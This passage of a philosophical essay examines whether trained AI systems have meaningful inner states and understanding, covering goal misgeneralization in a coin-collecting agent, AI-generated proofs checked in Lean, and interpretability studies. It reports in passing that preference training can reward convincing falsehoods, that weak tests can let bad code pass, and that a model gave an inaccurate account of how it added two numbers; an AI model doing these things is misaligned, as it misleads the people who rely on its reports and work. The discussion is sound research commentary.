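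This reading has a problem that the frog's doesn't. Suppose the developers had instead given 10 points for reaching the spot beside the far wall, whether or not the coin was there, and had ended the level then. The coin was on that spot in every training level, so with the same random numbers, both formulas would have given the same rewards and produced agents with identical weights. If the state means "coin" under one formula and "right-hand end" under the other, its meaning seems borrowed, because it depends on which formula people wrote even though the machine and its interactions with the game were the same.

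A defender can rightly answer that which formula the computer ran is a fact about the agent's history and doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. But the supposed difference in meaning then makes no difference to anything the agent did in training or will ever do. The case for meaning is stronger for the frog, because its ancestors must sometimes have snapped at specks of dirt and gone hungry. The difference between flies and other small, dark things could therefore affect which frogs survived. The agent's training had no such cases, because the coin was always at the right-hand end.

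Developers can separate the two formulas by moving the coin during training. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when the coin was in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels. Shah and colleagues repeated the original experiment for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and got the same misdirected behaviour. They then placed coins at random within the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere. With varied levels like these, the two formulas would give different rewards and so could produce different agents. This gives us a reason to say that the agent's state is about coins, and that reason doesn't rest only on what the developers wrote.

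### Whose purpose counts

The coin agent's developers wanted it to collect coins, but it behaved as though its goal was to reach the right-hand end of the level. Teleosemantics therefore needs to specify whose purpose fixes the content of the agent's inner states. Cappelen and Dever (2021) consider three candidates in *Making AI Intelligible*: the designer's purpose, the system's, and that of people and system together.

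Their main example is an imaginary program called SmartCredit. A woman named Lucie applies for a mortgage, and the bank rejects her because SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550. The program is a neural network that turns a long list of numbers about her finances and social media accounts into a single number between 1 and 1,000. Its developers trained it on millions of old cases, adjusting the network until its outputs came close to the scores human assessors had given. With different training cases, the same network could have learned to guess people's favourite films. Lucie asks what makes "550" an assessment of her creditworthiness.

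Whether a score is an error can depend on which of the three purposes we judge it by. Suppose the old assessors marked down everyone from one district, even people who reliably paid their debts, and SmartCredit learned to do the same. If the designers' purpose was to measure creditworthiness, a low score for a reliable borrower from that district is an error. If the system's purpose is the one it got from training, the same score may be correct, because it matches what an assessor would have given. If we consider the purpose of the people and the system together, the score is an error again, because the bank uses it to judge who is likely to repay.

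The number on the screen has a job only because people use it in a certain way, so its meaning seems to be derived from the purposes of the designers and the bank. But Lucie also points to a neuron in the middle of the network, which has produced the number 13,483, and asks what that means. The designers had no particular purpose for that neuron, and nobody at the bank uses its output. If its state means anything, the meaning has to come from what the neuron did for the network during training.

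### From predicting words to describing the world

Language models raise a further problem, because training on existing text compares their outputs only with more text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this with a thought experiment in which an octopus taps an undersea cable between two castaways. It learns the statistical patterns in their messages so well that it can cut the cable and answer in their place. Yet it has never seen a coconut or a tree, and only the castaways take its messages to be about them.

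Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that a model's states can be about the world if they carry information about it and if a history of learning or selection gives them a function that concerns it. A model can meet the first condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it. Similarly, a model's training text comes from people who have dealt with the world, so its states can carry information about the world through them.

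The second condition is harder to meet. The immediate function of a language model is to predict the next word, and its success depends only on the text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may help it do this. A model that keeps track of the physics will better predict the words of a physics textbook. Papineau's account of specific functions supports this reply. Training may keep a state because it helps to predict words, while the state's own function, like the heart's, is something more immediate, such as tracking temperature or distance. Experiments would have to show whether models contain such states.

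Even so, the loss doesn't measure whether a sentence is true. Many people have written, falsely, that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. A state that tracks what people say about the wall predicts such sentences better than one that tracks the wall itself. Usually both kinds of state would predict equally well, so the training history often leaves open whether a state is about the world or about what people say about it.

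Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore look to training on human preferences. The people who rate a model's replies are commonly told to prefer truthful ones, and whether a reply is true depends on the world. On their view, this training gives the model the function of producing true statements, so a false statement counts as a failure and not just as an unlikely string of words. Like the monkeys, the model can have this function without succeeding often.

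But raters can reward only what they believe, so a convincing false reply gets the same reward as a true one. On Papineau's account, the frog's signal can mean "fly" because pellets don't feed frogs, but a convincing falsehood is like a pellet that feeds the frog. To the extent that raters are fooled, preference training supports the view that the model's function is to say what raters will accept. Raters who check facts do tie the reward to the world, so the argument doesn't fail altogether. For some tasks, automatic checks, such as running a model's code against tests, can tie the reward to the world more closely. The function then concerns what the code does, although weak tests may let bad code through.

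Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model can acquire functions temporarily from a prompt. A user might list some colour words with the numerical codes for those colours and ask for the code for "cyan". The examples set the task, and success depends on facts about colour. This case is less persuasive because nothing selects or preserves the model's states while it answers. They cite evidence that the processing resembles learning, but teleosemantics requires a history that explains why a state is there, and a single prompt provides very little history.

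### Meaning without understanding

A model's words may also be meaningful even if nothing inside it is. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that language models have mental intentionality, but thinks it a mistake to conclude that their outputs are meaningless. An ant that happens to trace the shape of an English sentence on a beach hasn't used the sentence to say anything. Unlike the ant's tracks, a language model's outputs depend on a language that people already use. Grindrod applies Millikan's theory to the words themselves, which have functions of their own within that language. The word "coconut" in a model's reply can therefore be about coconuts even if the model has no thoughts about them.

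This is a plausible account of the words, but it gives no reason to credit the model with a mind. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that Millikan's theory cannot justify attributing mental properties to the machine, even if it applies to the outputs. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) allows that words and inner states may both refer to things, because people's dealings with the world shape language and training turns its patterns into numerical relations inside the model. Rhee calls this reference derivative and denies that it is human understanding. But "derivative" here means that the connection with the world depends on other people, as it does for most people's thoughts about uranium. It doesn't follow that the model's states have meaning only because somebody interprets them.

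Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that models understand anything, and they think states about the world are unlikely to be enough for understanding. A critic in *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what we gain by establishing that models have such states if the states are not evidence of understanding. Establishing this answers the objection that nothing inside a machine could be about the world because people chose its score. It also lets us say that a model can be wrong about the world, since a system has to represent something before it can get it wrong.

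Understanding why something is so takes more than a meaningful inner state. It also requires, among other things, the ability to cope with changed cases. Even if the frog's signal does mean "fly", a frog surrounded by dead flies will starve because they don't move. It has a state about food but doesn't understand what makes a fly worth eating. The coin agent also failed to cope with change. It had reached the coin in every level it completed in training, but ran past it when somebody moved it.

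## What does understanding an idea require beyond scoring it?

Like the coin agent, people can give the right answer in familiar cases without knowing why it is right. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have tried to say what such people lack. Mathematics is a good place to test their accounts, because a computer can check a proof exactly without understanding the argument. In 2026, AI systems produced proofs of famous problems that passed such checks before anyone understood them.

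### Reasons and connections

A child can know that two even numbers always add up to an even number because her teacher told her so. She can learn the reason in the same way, and repeat on request that even numbers consist of pairs. In *Understanding Why* (2016), Alison Hills asks for more. Suppose *p* is true because of *q*. On her account, someone who understands why *p* is true can, at least to some degree:

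1. follow somebody else's explanation of why *p* is true
2. explain it in her own words
3. draw the conclusion *p* from *q*
4. draw a similar conclusion, *p*′, from a similar reason, *q*′
5. give *q* as the reason when told *p*
6. give *q*′ as the reason when told *p*′

A child with these abilities can work out that two odd numbers also have an even sum, because each leaves one over when split into pairs, and the two leftovers make another pair. She can see that three odd numbers still leave one over. Handling variations like these is the hardest of the abilities to fake, since nobody can memorise an answer for every one. Hills thinks a reliable teacher can give a pupil knowledge of why something is true just by telling her, but that understanding usually takes more.

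In *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), Jonathan Kvanvig argues that a person can know many separate facts about a subject but understands it only when she grasps how they explain and support one another. He imagines a reader who can correctly answer any question about how the Comanche came to dominate the southern plains of North America. He thinks she understands this even if her sources were right only by luck. Stephen Grimm replied in 2006 that such luck prevents understanding, just as it prevents knowledge. For Grimm, grasping a connection means seeing how one thing depends on another, and so being able to anticipate how the first would change if the second did.

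If Kvanvig is right, a language model with a true and well-connected picture of a subject could understand it even if its training text was haphazard. If Grimm is right, it also matters whether training was a reliable way to get that picture. Neither account makes understanding depend on who chose the loss function, but both require much more than scoring. A program can sort sums into odd and even by the last digit, and be right every time, without having any of the abilities on Hills's list.

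### Whether grasping has to be conscious

Most people can say that the Sun is about 150 million kilometres away, and calculate with the figure, long before the distance sinks in. David Bourget argued in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* (2017) that grasping consists of these moments of sinking in. On his view, to grasp a claim is to have a conscious experience with that content, so a system with every ability on Hills's list but no conscious experience would grasp nothing.

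The experience is not enough by itself. The mathematician Henri Poincaré felt completely certain of an idea that came to him as he stepped onto a bus. The idea was right, but he added that the same feeling sometimes accompanied ideas that turned out to be wrong when he tried to prove them. It is harder to say whether understanding could exist without any experience. A mathematician in a dreamless sleep still understands her theorems, which suggests that understanding is something she has rather than something happening to her. Bourget's defenders can answer that she understands them because she would have the right experiences if she woke and thought about them.

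If grasping an idea requires consciousness, then we can't tell from a machine's outputs whether it understands, because the dispute is about whether conscious experience accompanies them. The objection also wouldn't depend on who set the score.

### Competence without comprehension

Dennett thought that philosophers usually get the order of explanation backwards by assuming that a creature must comprehend something before it can be good at it. He called the alternative "competence without comprehension" and set it out at length in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017). Termites build well-ventilated mounds, though no termite has any idea of the design. In the 1930s, "computers" were people who did calculations for a living, and they had to understand some arithmetic. Dennett credits Alan Turing with realising that a machine could do perfect arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is.

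Dennett held that comprehension consists of more competences and comes in degrees. He did not conclude that it is an illusion or that machines can never have it. A small child who says "Daddy is a doctor" may know that doctors make sick people better but not that they need a qualification. It would be odd to insist that she understands the sentence either completely or not at all. Her understanding grows gradually as she learns to answer more questions about doctors and correct more mistakes.

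This view is closer to Hills's than it first appears, because the abilities she describes also come in degrees. But being very good at one task doesn't necessarily amount to understanding. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person but can do almost nothing else with numbers. On the graded view, understanding depends on the range of related things a system can do, such as explaining a result, noticing when it doesn't apply and using it somewhere new. Some philosophers would add a different kind of requirement, that a person who understands also cares whether her reasons are true.

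### What a proof checker certifies

A proof checker is a nearly perfect test of whether a proof is correct. Mathematicians most often use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013. The Indian Express explains that Lean relies on a correspondence between logic and programming. A mathematical statement corresponds to a type, which is a kind of thing a program can produce, and a proof corresponds to a program that produces something of that type. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks that the program has the right type. If it does, the statement follows from the axioms. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can confirm that a company's accounts balance without knowing the business.

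Lean would also accept proofs of an endless series of trivial theorems. In Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates imagines a machine proving that the square of any multiple of two is a multiple of four, then that the square of any multiple of three is a multiple of nine, and so on.

A pass also doesn't certify the argument that a person reads on paper, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show with some small examples. They take the claim that

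*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The claim is true, because *p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and neither factor is negative in that range. But the written "proof" they start from factorises it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong. At *x* = 0, for instance, that expression gives −1 and *p* gives 1. When a user asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to write this argument in Lean, it found the correct factors and returned a proof that passed. The pass shows that the claim is true. Anyone who took it as a certificate for the written argument would be mistaken.

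In another of their examples, the written proof is sound but the model returned a different one. The theorem is about a square grid of numbers that is unchanged when flipped across its diagonal, so that *a*ᵢⱼ = *a*ⱼᵢ. It says that if you multiply the grid by itself as a matrix, the sum of the result's diagonal is never negative. The written proof first rotates the grid into a form with zeros everywhere off the diagonal. The model's proof works directly with the sum, which adds up all the products *a*ᵢⱼ*a*ⱼᵢ, and uses the symmetry to turn each product into a square. Lean accepts this proof, as it would accept a faithful version of the written one. A person who understands why the theorem is true could also say what happens without the symmetry, which Lean's verdict on the theorem doesn't cover. For example, the grid with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) gives a sum of −2, because its off-diagonal products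 are negative.

People can also use Lean to check proofs they don't fully understand. In 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a computer check of a difficult theorem because he still had small doubts about its proof. According to slides from Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. They must have understood a good deal to simplify it, so their understanding looks more like one of Dennett's intermediate degrees than like an auditor's.

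### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an unreleased system had proved that a flow can break down. About 10,000 copies of the system worked on the problem at once. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* describes the proposed flow as a vortex that shrinks and speeds up while its total energy stays finite.

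*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account, in which the search took about 88 hours and GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing and checking the Lean version. Willison also reports a dispute about where the ideas came from. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on the problem with the help of AI models, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its system on their sessions. He says the company told him that the model did not look up user data, but the company did not answer his question about training. The answer would affect how much of the proof's central idea we could credit to the system.

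Two weeks after the announcement, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that extracting any human understanding from the 166-page paper had been very difficult. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it was not written for humans. Mathematicians still believed the proof was technically correct, in large part because of the Lean version.

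Bastounis and his co-authors then compared the paper with the Lean code and found that the two do not match. One example concerns a step that solves an equation with a function *F* as its input. Write ‖*G*‖ₘ for the largest size that a function *G* or any of its derivatives up to order *m* reaches. The paper claims a bound on the solution, *N*⁻¹*F*, of the form

‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C*‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄

whereas the closest bound in the Lean code is

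‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K*‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

Here *C* and *K* are constants that may depend on *m*. The Lean bound is weaker because it requires control over one more derivative of *F*. The difference comes from a sum in the argument, which has one term for each point *k* of an infinite two-dimensional grid. The paper uses terms of size 1/(1 + |*k*|)³, while the code uses 1/(1 + |*k*|)⁴. The cube is enough to make the sum finite, because the number of grid points at a distance of about *r* grows in proportion to *r*, so the total behaves like a sum of 1/*r*². The paper's step may be correct, but the Lean code doesn't confirm it. In another example, about the effect of pressure, both the bound and its argument differ.

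Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. They prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics, and that the task is in a precise sense harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Because this result is about all possible texts, it doesn't rule out that a careful translator, human or machine, could get a particular paper right.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that by early November, Hansen thought the Lean code did solve the problem, and OpenAI said its models might have found two distinct proofs. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result of their own. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that two days later, nobody outside their team had checked it.

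### The 722 manuscripts and the Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts by AI, which it grouped into 372 families of results. The next day it withdrew three of them because a sign error in one had ruined an argument and a construction on which the other two depended. The Indian Express reported in mid-October that 300 of the remaining 719 had a Lean proof of their main result. Readers can trust those 300 results even if they find the manuscripts hard to follow, but they have to read the other 419 to find any mistakes like the sign error.

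The Riemann hypothesis concerns the prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7. A formula gives a good estimate of how many primes lie below a given number, but the true count is sometimes higher and sometimes lower. How large the error can get depends on where the zeta function equals zero. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all these points lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If he was right, the error stays as small as possible.

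On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. He published a short note and 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that he put the proof's length at more than 250,000 pages, which would take someone reading 100 pages a day nearly seven years to read.

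A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it. They used four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published the week before:

- **The statement is correct.** Experts had already vetted the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
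- **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared its final theorem with the one in Mathlib.
- **The proof is valid.** Several checkers accepted it, including some by outside programmers in different programming languages.

These checks address the usual worries. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that the same bug is unlikely to occur in separately written checkers. The results table in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) shows that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. A mismatch between paper and code, as in the Navier–Stokes case, can't arise here because there was no paper.

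The proof is therefore about as certain to be correct as a proof can be. But the Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved in late November, according to IlSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo*. Before it considers a prize, the institute requires a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. People had also barely begun to understand the proof. The mathematician Daniel Litt said that no human understood it yet, as ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports, and Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* says that Alpöge himself did not yet understand all of its arguments. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof in that condition, according to a press report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis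 been solved?*

Mathematicians have excellent grounds for believing the Riemann hypothesis but can't yet say why it is true. In Hills's terms, they are like the child whose teacher told her that even numbers have even sums.

### Proofs that people can use

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that OpenAI answered the Navier–Stokes question without clearly solving it. They distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check. An intelligible proof conveys ideas that mathematicians can grasp, explain to each other, connect with what they already know and use in further work. Logical proofs used to come with intelligible ones, because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first having some of the ideas that make the theorem true. De Toffoli and Duede think that AI has now separated the two, and that a genuine proof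 has to be both. They point out that the Clay Institute said it wanted a proof about Navier–Stokes "Because a proof gives not only certitude, but also understanding."

An intelligible argument can also fail as a logical proof. In 1993, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained that the geometer William Thurston had hindered other mathematicians by announcing a major insight about three-dimensional spaces without a complete enough proof. Thurston replied the next year in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He thought the right question was how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, not how they prove theorems. His example was the four-colour theorem, which implies that four colours are enough for any map on which neighbouring countries must differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a massive computer calculation. Thurston believed the controversy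 that followed came from a wish to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was.

The mathematician Terence Tao applied a similar view to AI in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October 2026. According to The Indian Express, he argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, and that blindly optimising for it is now "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics". He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore a coast but aren't their destination. Failed attempts and partial progress often teach more than the final solution, and a machine that reaches the solution at once may cut them short. In the terms used for optimisers, the number of solved problems was a proxy for understanding that worked well while people had to develop new ideas to solve anything hard.

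But people can sometimes understand AI proofs. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that one week later, human researchers adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture. Boris Alexeev, who works at OpenAI, did not announce a complete Lean version of the counterexample until late June. So people had understood the idea well enough to reuse it before a machine had checked the whole argument.

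Human experts have also made sense of an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). De Toffoli and Duede can accept these cases, since they expect future systems to produce proofs that are both valid and intelligible. But the cases show that machine proofs don't have to be as obscure as the Navier–Stokes paper.

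Intelligibility also depends on the reader. If somebody writes a clear account of the Riemann proof next year, mathematicians will have an intelligible proof, but the way Claude and Alpöge found it will not have changed. De Toffoli and Duede's distinction is therefore a good way to judge what a proof is worth to mathematicians, but not what happened in the system that helped produce it.

### What a proof reveals about its producer

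People's failure to understand a proof doesn't show that the machine that wrote it failed to understand it too. Thurston's readers had difficulty with his work, but that was no evidence that he didn't understand it. As a young man, he proved results about foliations so quickly that other mathematicians started to leave the field. He later concluded that he had given them finished theorems when they also wanted the way of thinking behind them.

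Thurston could answer questions about his theorems, though, so anyone who asked him would soon have found out what he understood. Mathematicians can't question the Navier–Stokes system in the same way, because OpenAI has not released it. The lack of a readable explanation counts a little against such a system, since an author who understands a proof can usually outline the idea. But it is weak evidence if nobody rewarded the system for explaining anything.

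A valid proof also doesn't show that its producer understood it. A program could generate every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and pass each one to Lean. Given unlimited time, it would find a proof of every provable statement, and it would understand those proofs no better than the phrase program understood Hamlet. No real system can work that way, because with 30 symbols there are about 10^1477 strings of 1,000 characters, and interesting proofs are far longer. A system that finds long proofs within days must have some way of telling promising steps from hopeless ones.

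That is a real competence, but such competence doesn't always amount to understanding. SAT solvers are programs that search for a way to satisfy a long list of yes-or-no conditions, or prove that there isn't one. They rule out vast numbers of possibilities at a time, and mathematicians have used them to settle open problems. Yet few people would say that a SAT solver understands the result.

The published results contain some evidence of broader abilities, though it is hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra replaced a false factorisation with the true one, so it did more than transcribe the argument in front of it. The mismatch between the Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean version is more ambiguous. The Lean code would look the same whether the translator couldn't follow the paper and departed from it by mistake, or understood it well enough to see that a weaker bound would do and chose that bound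 because it was easier to prove.

Human involvement makes the Riemann proof even harder to interpret. The mathematician Steven Strogatz thought that Alpöge had played a central part in telling Claude which ideas to explore, and compared the two to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Alpöge said that Claude far outpaced him near the end. If both are right, Alpöge provided much of the direction and Claude many of the steps, and neither has yet shown an understanding of the whole proof.

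The unit-distance case comes closest to a test of understanding, because human researchers applied the idea in the machine's output to a second conjecture. Their week's work shows what they had grasped. It also shows that the output contained an idea worth having, much as a phrase that a program found by matching letters can mean something to a reader. Testing whether the machine had also grasped the idea would have required giving it the second conjecture without any hint that the same technique would work. Both results are now public, so a later model may draw on published accounts of the connection. A fair test would therefore need a problem that nobody has yet linked to the technique.

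## What do experiments inside trained models show about understanding?

Testing a system on new problems can help show what it has grasped, but its score doesn't show how it found the answers. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in an enormous table. If the table covers all the questions on a test, the machine scores as well as somebody who understands the subject. Adding questions doesn't solve the problem, since a bigger table would cover those too.

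Researchers can also examine what happens inside a trained network between the question and the answer. They can record its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing an input, and alter them to see how its behavior changes.

### A game board inside a network

In the board game Othello, a move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on such lists without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The model learned to produce legal moves, even after an opening that Li's team had left out of the training games. That opening accounts for a quarter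 of the possible games.

Li's team used a probe to test whether the model kept track of the board. A probe is a second program that learns to predict some fact from the model's activations. The best probes got the contents of a square wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the activations might record only the list of moves. A powerful enough probe could then learn the rules of Othello and work out the board from those moves.

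A simpler kind of probe guards against this. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and a constant, and predicts that the square holds a certain kind of disc if the total is positive. These probes did badly at finding black and white discs. Neel Nanda and colleagues then used them to look for "mine" and "yours", the discs of the player about to move and those of the opponent, and the probes were almost perfect.

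Both teams also edited the activations. When they changed the model's record of a disc, it chose moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. The model must have been using the record to choose its moves, which no probe could have shown. Nanda's team found, though, that it relied on this record less near the end of a game, perhaps because a shortcut works well enough when few squares are empty.

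### Addition on a clock face

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a tiny network to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 55 + 71 = 13. Clocks add modulo 12 in the same way, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and scored it on correct answers with a penalty for large weights.

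The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it hadn't trained on, as it would if it had only memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it got nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Nanda and his co-authors worked out the method that the network had found. Imagine a clock with 113 hours. If you turn its hand by 55 hours and then by another 71, it ends up pointing to 13. The network does this with coordinates. It converts each number into an angle and represents the angle by its cosine and sine, which give the position of a point on a circle. It then combines the two angles, *x* and *y*, by a standard rule from trigonometry,

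cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

and a similar rule for the sine. Finally, it rates each possible answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* by calculating

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

which equals 1 when *c* is correct. Here *k* is the number of times that the 113 hours wrap around the circle.

One value of *k* isn't enough to separate the correct answer clearly from all the wrong ones. If *k* is 1, then 13, the correct answer to 55 + 71, gets a rating of 1, but 14 gets 0.998, so a small error could make the network choose 14. If *k* is 52, 14 gets only −0.97, but 63 gets 0.998. The network avoids both mistakes by adding the ratings for five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 13 gets a total of 5, while 14 gets about −2 and 63 about 0.1.

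The researchers tested this account by removing frequencies from the calculation. The network did no better than chance without those five, but slightly better than before when they removed all the others instead.

People chose the score, but its formula doesn't involve circles or angles, and nobody could have worked out the method from it. The choice still mattered, because networks trained without a penalty on large weights, or some similar pressure, did not make the jump. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can also produce different circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation.

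Researchers can also overlook a simple method by looking for the wrong thing, as they did at first with the Othello discs. Multiplication modulo a prime number seemed to need a much messier method than addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a network turns it into addition by writing each number as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that an image-generating network learned modular addition by trigonometric steps much like those reported in 2023. These replications are recent, but the networks still do only one kind of arithmetic.

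### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits well enough to predict them. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits with a law of gravity that also applied to much else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the law. The researchers simulated planets moving around a sun in 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were nearly perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 means no error.

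The researchers then trained the network further on examples of gravitational force. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to

*m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. A network that had found this law should need few examples, but its predictions were poor. The team used a program to search for the formula that best matched the network's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law.

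The comparison is a little unfair. A planet's path reveals very little about its own mass, because a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is also harder to move. But that can't be the whole explanation, since three of the five formulas leave out distance, which can be worked out from the positions.

The failure may have more to do with how the researchers built and trained this network than with prediction itself. Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier study that used a different network design to recover Newton's law from orbital data. A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), argues that what these networks learn depends on their inductive biases, or built-in preferences for some patterns over others. So a network trained to predict can learn a law, but nearly perfect predictions don't guarantee that it has.

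Vafa's team also tested networks trained on Othello. They gave each board position a random label, trained each network on a few labelled examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different move sequences that led to the same board. A network with the usual language-model design scored 0.703, where 1 is perfect, and one with no Othello training scored 0.708. When the team trained a network to output the whole board, the board it produced often had some wrong squares but still allowed the right set of legal moves.

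This is consistent with the editing experiments, because a network can use a record of the board to choose moves without using it when learning something else. A person who understood the game would use the same knowledge of the board for both.

### Definitions that models misapply

An examiner who asks for the definition of a haiku assumes that a student who can give it can also recognize one. According to *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), this assumption holds for people because they misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Somebody who thinks that the middle line has eight syllables will both define haikus wrongly and write them wrongly. A language model, however, may define a concept correctly and still misapply it. GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and then filled a gap in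 such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the words didn't rhyme.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. Even after a correct definition, they failed 40 per cent of the time when they had to produce an example of the concept, and 40 per cent of the time when they had to edit one. They also misjudged about 27.5 per cent of the examples they had to classify. (The published figure is 0.55, because the researchers doubled the error rate so that pure guessing would score 1.)

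A correct definition was therefore poor evidence that these models could use a concept. It is less clear how people would have done, since many students can define an equilibrium in game theory but make mistakes when finding one. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't fail in these ways, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison between people and the models. All seven models are out of date, so we can't infer from these rates how often current ones fail.

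Even at the time, models varied widely. In another test, each model produced an example of a concept, or something that wasn't one, and later judged its own work. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, compared with about 1.5 per cent for o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason in steps. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on a test in which models answered new questions related to ones they had got right, then graded their own answers.

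### What models can report about themselves

Hills counts explaining something in one's own words as a sign of understanding, so it matters whether a model's explanations reflect how it gets its answers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and now outdated Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. The model estimated the rough size of the sum and, in parallel, worked out that the last digit was 5. Combining the two results gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

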